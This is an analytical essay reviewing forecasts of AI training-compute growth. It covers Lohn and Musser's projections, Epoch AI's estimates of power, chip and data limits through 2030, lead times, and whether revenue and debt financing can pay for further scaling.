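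US policy soon focused on chips instead. When Musser presented this research at a CSET event in May 2023, the government had recently restricted exports of advanced computing technology. CSET's survey of more than 400 AI researchers suggested that most needed talent more than compute. This is weak evidence against the export controls, because a shortage of compute can hold back the few developers of the largest models even if most researchers have enough of it.

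### What happened to the trend

The 3.4-month doubling trend did break. Had it continued, training the largest model at the end of 2025 would have taken about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times the largest known run. The forecast that the trend would end deserves only partial credit, because the largest models had already fallen below it when Lohn and Musser wrote.

Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied. Later in their report, they mentioned this shortfall as a sign that growth might already have slowed.

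Growth then slowed but remained very fast. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) found that a line with a bend fitted the compute of the largest models far better than a straight one. Epoch AI confirmed the bend in 2024 and placed it around 2018. After the bend, compute for the ten largest models, excluding two unusually large AlphaGo systems, still grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 implies between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

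Lohn thought diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend more. On one set of programming problems, a model that cost $10 million to train would succeed 64% of the time and a $100 million model 74%. Extending the curve to a trillion dollars gave only 91%, and researchers had already reached 94.4% by adapting GPT-4. But that reluctance did not last. Epoch AI now estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Lohn had noted that a small improvement in performance might be valuable enough to justify the cost.

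Scale also remained central to progress. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale, and in November 2026 it still described AI progress as "dominated by scale". Algorithms also mattered a great deal, as Lohn and Musser had predicted and the reasoning models showed, but developers mostly combined better methods with more compute. Lohn told Transformer in 2025 that xAI had relied so heavily on scale for Grok 4 because algorithms are hard, while money is "costly, but easy".

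Lohn and Musser's estimates for the two hypothetical models proved more accurate than the trend. They estimated that "GPT-4" would take 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what the real one used, and cost $200 million, compared with the $100 million that OpenAI said it spent. Their 100-trillion-parameter model would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used in 2025. They had compared that project to the budget of a nation-state, but a private company completed a training run of that size within four years. They overestimated the number of parameters because developers learned to train smaller models on more data.

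### The cost calculation with slower growth

Lohn and Musser's date for when training costs would reach US GDP depends on a trend line that was already too high in 2020 and then rose too fast. Their method also works with better inputs, although neither they nor Epoch AI published the result of using them. At their prices, GPT-3 cost $1.65 million to train in May 2020. If US GDP grows 3% a year, as they assumed, that cost has to double about 24 times to match GDP, which takes 12 years at one doubling every six months. The last column of the table assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every four years.

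| Cost of one training run | 3.4-month doubling, constant prices | 6-month doubling, constant prices | 6-month doubling, cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion (National Ignition Facility) | October 2022 | late 2025 | autumn 2026 |
| $13.25 billion (search for the Higgs boson) | May 2023 | late 2026 | late 2027 |
| US GDP | June 2026 | 2032 | 2034 |

At constant prices, the GDP date moves six years later. With cheaper chips, it moves between seven and eight years later, from November 2026 to 2034. Other reasonable inputs move it a few years earlier or later. If compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the constant-price date is late 2030. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, as it has since 2023, fourfold growth in compute can continue until about 2037. Starting from the more realistic $4.6 million for GPT-3 makes the dates in the last two columns nine or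 ten months earlier.

The cost argument still holds, but with a later date. That date is only an outer limit, since nobody will spend a year's GDP on one model and growth would have to slow well before then. The think tank CNAS (2024) similarly argued that rising costs or weaker hardware gains might slow compute growth in the 2030s, later than Lohn and Musser's date, and leave progress to depend heavily on algorithms.

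## Later estimates of how far money, power and chips can carry the growth

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Lohn and Musser had assumed that chip production would stay at its 2021 level, but Epoch AI allowed for planned chip factories, power stations and data centers. It estimated the largest training run that one developer could carry out by 2030 under each of four limits.

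| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power, from data centers across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that developers would be limited first by power and then by chips. Such a run would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

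### What a run of that size would need

Epoch AI estimated the power by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but its power demand grows much less. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to do four times as much computation per watt. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that, and a run that lasts three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

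27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW

US data centers together used about 20 GW on average in 2024. A single campus might supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and a developer could split a training run among several sites if it needed more. Epoch AI expected US data centers to have 90 GW of capacity by then, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one run.

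AI data centers have grown much faster than that. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and according to its *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Buyers had not yet installed all of those chips, but the country was already most of the way to the AI power capacity that the 2024 study expected for 2030.

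For chips, the central estimate was that one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, limited production more than the factories that make processors did. Both were still the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Epoch AI based its data estimate on about 500 trillion words of distinct text on the indexed web, which it expected to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. The upper and lower estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, largely because nobody knows how much of this data is good enough to train on or how many times a model can usefully be trained on it.

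Communication delay limits the size of a training run because chips have to wait for one another's results in every training step, and larger models need more steps. Developers can reduce the number of steps by processing more text in each one, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model less. The limit set by communication delay is well above the size of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible.

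The study did not address whether anyone would pay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, 6 GW would cost $300 billion.

### How long a training run can usefully last

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI expects this to end soon. Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can do more computation by starting earlier, but it then has to use older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date provides:

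effective compute ∝ *L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If the current trend continues, the longest runs would reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

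If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could avoid this by adding chips faster. A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 10 million H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI.

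### Lead times

Adding chips also takes longer as projects get bigger. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this would soon slow the growth of compute. Investors do not know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are likely to pay for a smaller one and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The wait between decisions depends on the lead time, the delay between planning a project and using it, so it gets longer as investments grow.

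| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

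Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The five-year delay is the weakest part of the argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so a rule of one extra year of lead time per tenfold increase adds less than two years. The rest of the delay depends on how delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment, which Edelman and Ho describe only briefly. They also write near the end that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although their estimate everywhere else is a year, which fits the table better.

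Edelman and Ho considered several objections and accepted that any of them could reduce the delay, but did not expect them to prevent a slowdown. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years, and a government determined to move quickly could shorten other projects too. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Better benchmarks might also let investors judge a model's economic value before its release.

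Their argument applies first to a company's stock of compute. They thought training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies used a larger share of their chips for training.

### Whether the slowdown has begun

By late 2026, the leading companies' spending on compute showed no sign of slowing. Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's was growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth that Edelman and Ho had extrapolated. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026.

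It is less clear whether the supply of chips will limit the growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. That drop came before Edelman and Ho wrote, and 2023 was unusual because ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, begin to add to the total.

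Lead times are about as long as Edelman and Ho estimated. A gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. But long projects slow growth only if investors wait for one to pay off before funding the next, and so far they have not. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but if investors declined to fund a gigawatt project that year, the effect would not appear in the figures until about 2028.

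### A rising share of the world's chips

Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, while new supply grows 2.5 times. Once runs stop getting longer, the share of the world's chips that the largest run occupies therefore has to double every year:

share after *t* years = starting share × (5 / 2.5)^*t*

A run that occupies 3% of the chips would need 96% of them five years later, which is more than any developer could get. If the practical maximum is about a quarter, as the 2024 study's power estimate implies, the trend can continue for only three more years.

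The 3% is illustrative but about right. A three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would occupy about 2% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 if they ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. Starting from 1% instead of 3% postpones the limit by a year and a half. Faster growth in supply also postpones it. The total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling every year, runs that started at 3% of the stock would take about seven years to reach all of it.

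Companies can also take chips from other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers, including Google's and Meta's AI labs, together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI.

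This room could disappear quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's stock of compute and quadrupled their share of it in absolute terms every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips, from a level already close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

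Each company must divide its computing power between training models and running them for customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10 times a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size is growing 3.4 times. The demand figure is rough because it relies on token totals from Google and other providers that do not show how large the models were. Still, Axios reported that by April 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

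Better hardware has relieved some of the pressure. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times, because running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips. However, a company that moves chips from serving customers to training gives up revenue that would pay for more chips.

### Whether revenue can pay for the next tenfold increase

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If the computation a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, buying ten times as much compute in 2028 as in 2026 would cost about $225 billion. OpenAI's revenue would have to more than double in both 2027 and 2028 to keep pace with that spending.

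So far it has grown faster than that. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But OpenAI's operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), and it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

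Anthropic is closer than OpenAI to covering its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, it made a profit. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

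Optimists point out that revenue growth has sped up as the companies have become larger, although growth normally slows with size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026, to $105 billion. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more compute for the next models.

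Developers also do not need to have the money in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Anthropic will lease the chips for five years, and its payments will repay the lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

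The terms of the loans weaken this evidence. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt, partly because they are last in line for repayment. The lenders were mostly trusting Broadcom and Google, whose capacity to guarantee debt is limited.

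Sceptics can also point to signs of financial strain at the companies that build the data centers. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building. The Information has described capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck.

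The recent surge in revenue may also be temporary. You and Bye compare the boom in coding agents to the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year, enough to keep up with the company's spending on compute. But Anthropic already spends nearly 60% of its revenue on compute. If revenue only doubled each year while compute spending kept quadrupling, that spending would exceed revenue within about nine months.

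Anthropic has nevertheless committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company says its long-term capacity will replace short-term compute that costs significantly more, so part of the commitment should lower its costs. Paying for the rest depends on revenue continuing to grow for years.

One more tenfold increase therefore looks affordable if revenue continues to at least double each year. Several more would require AI to become a large part of the economy. You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They do not offer this as a forecast, but it implies that either revenue growth slows within six years or AI will have transformed the economy.

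### When a run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. When such a run would happen depends on the growth rate and the starting point. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, was 1/400 of that size, and GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, was 1/200.

| Growth in training compute | Starting from Grok 4 | Starting from GPT-6 Astra |
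|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | early 2029 | around the start of 2030 |
| 4 times a year | late 2029 | mid-2030 |
| 2.5 times a year, the growth rate of new chip supply | early 2032 | mid-2032 |

The early-2029 date leaves little time for construction. If the run needs $300 billion of new capacity and a new chip factory, Edelman and Ho's lead times imply that work had to begin in 2024 or 2025. If the largest run can no longer take a rising share of the world's chips, its training compute should grow 2.5 times a year, and the run would come about three years later than on the fivefold trend from Grok 4.
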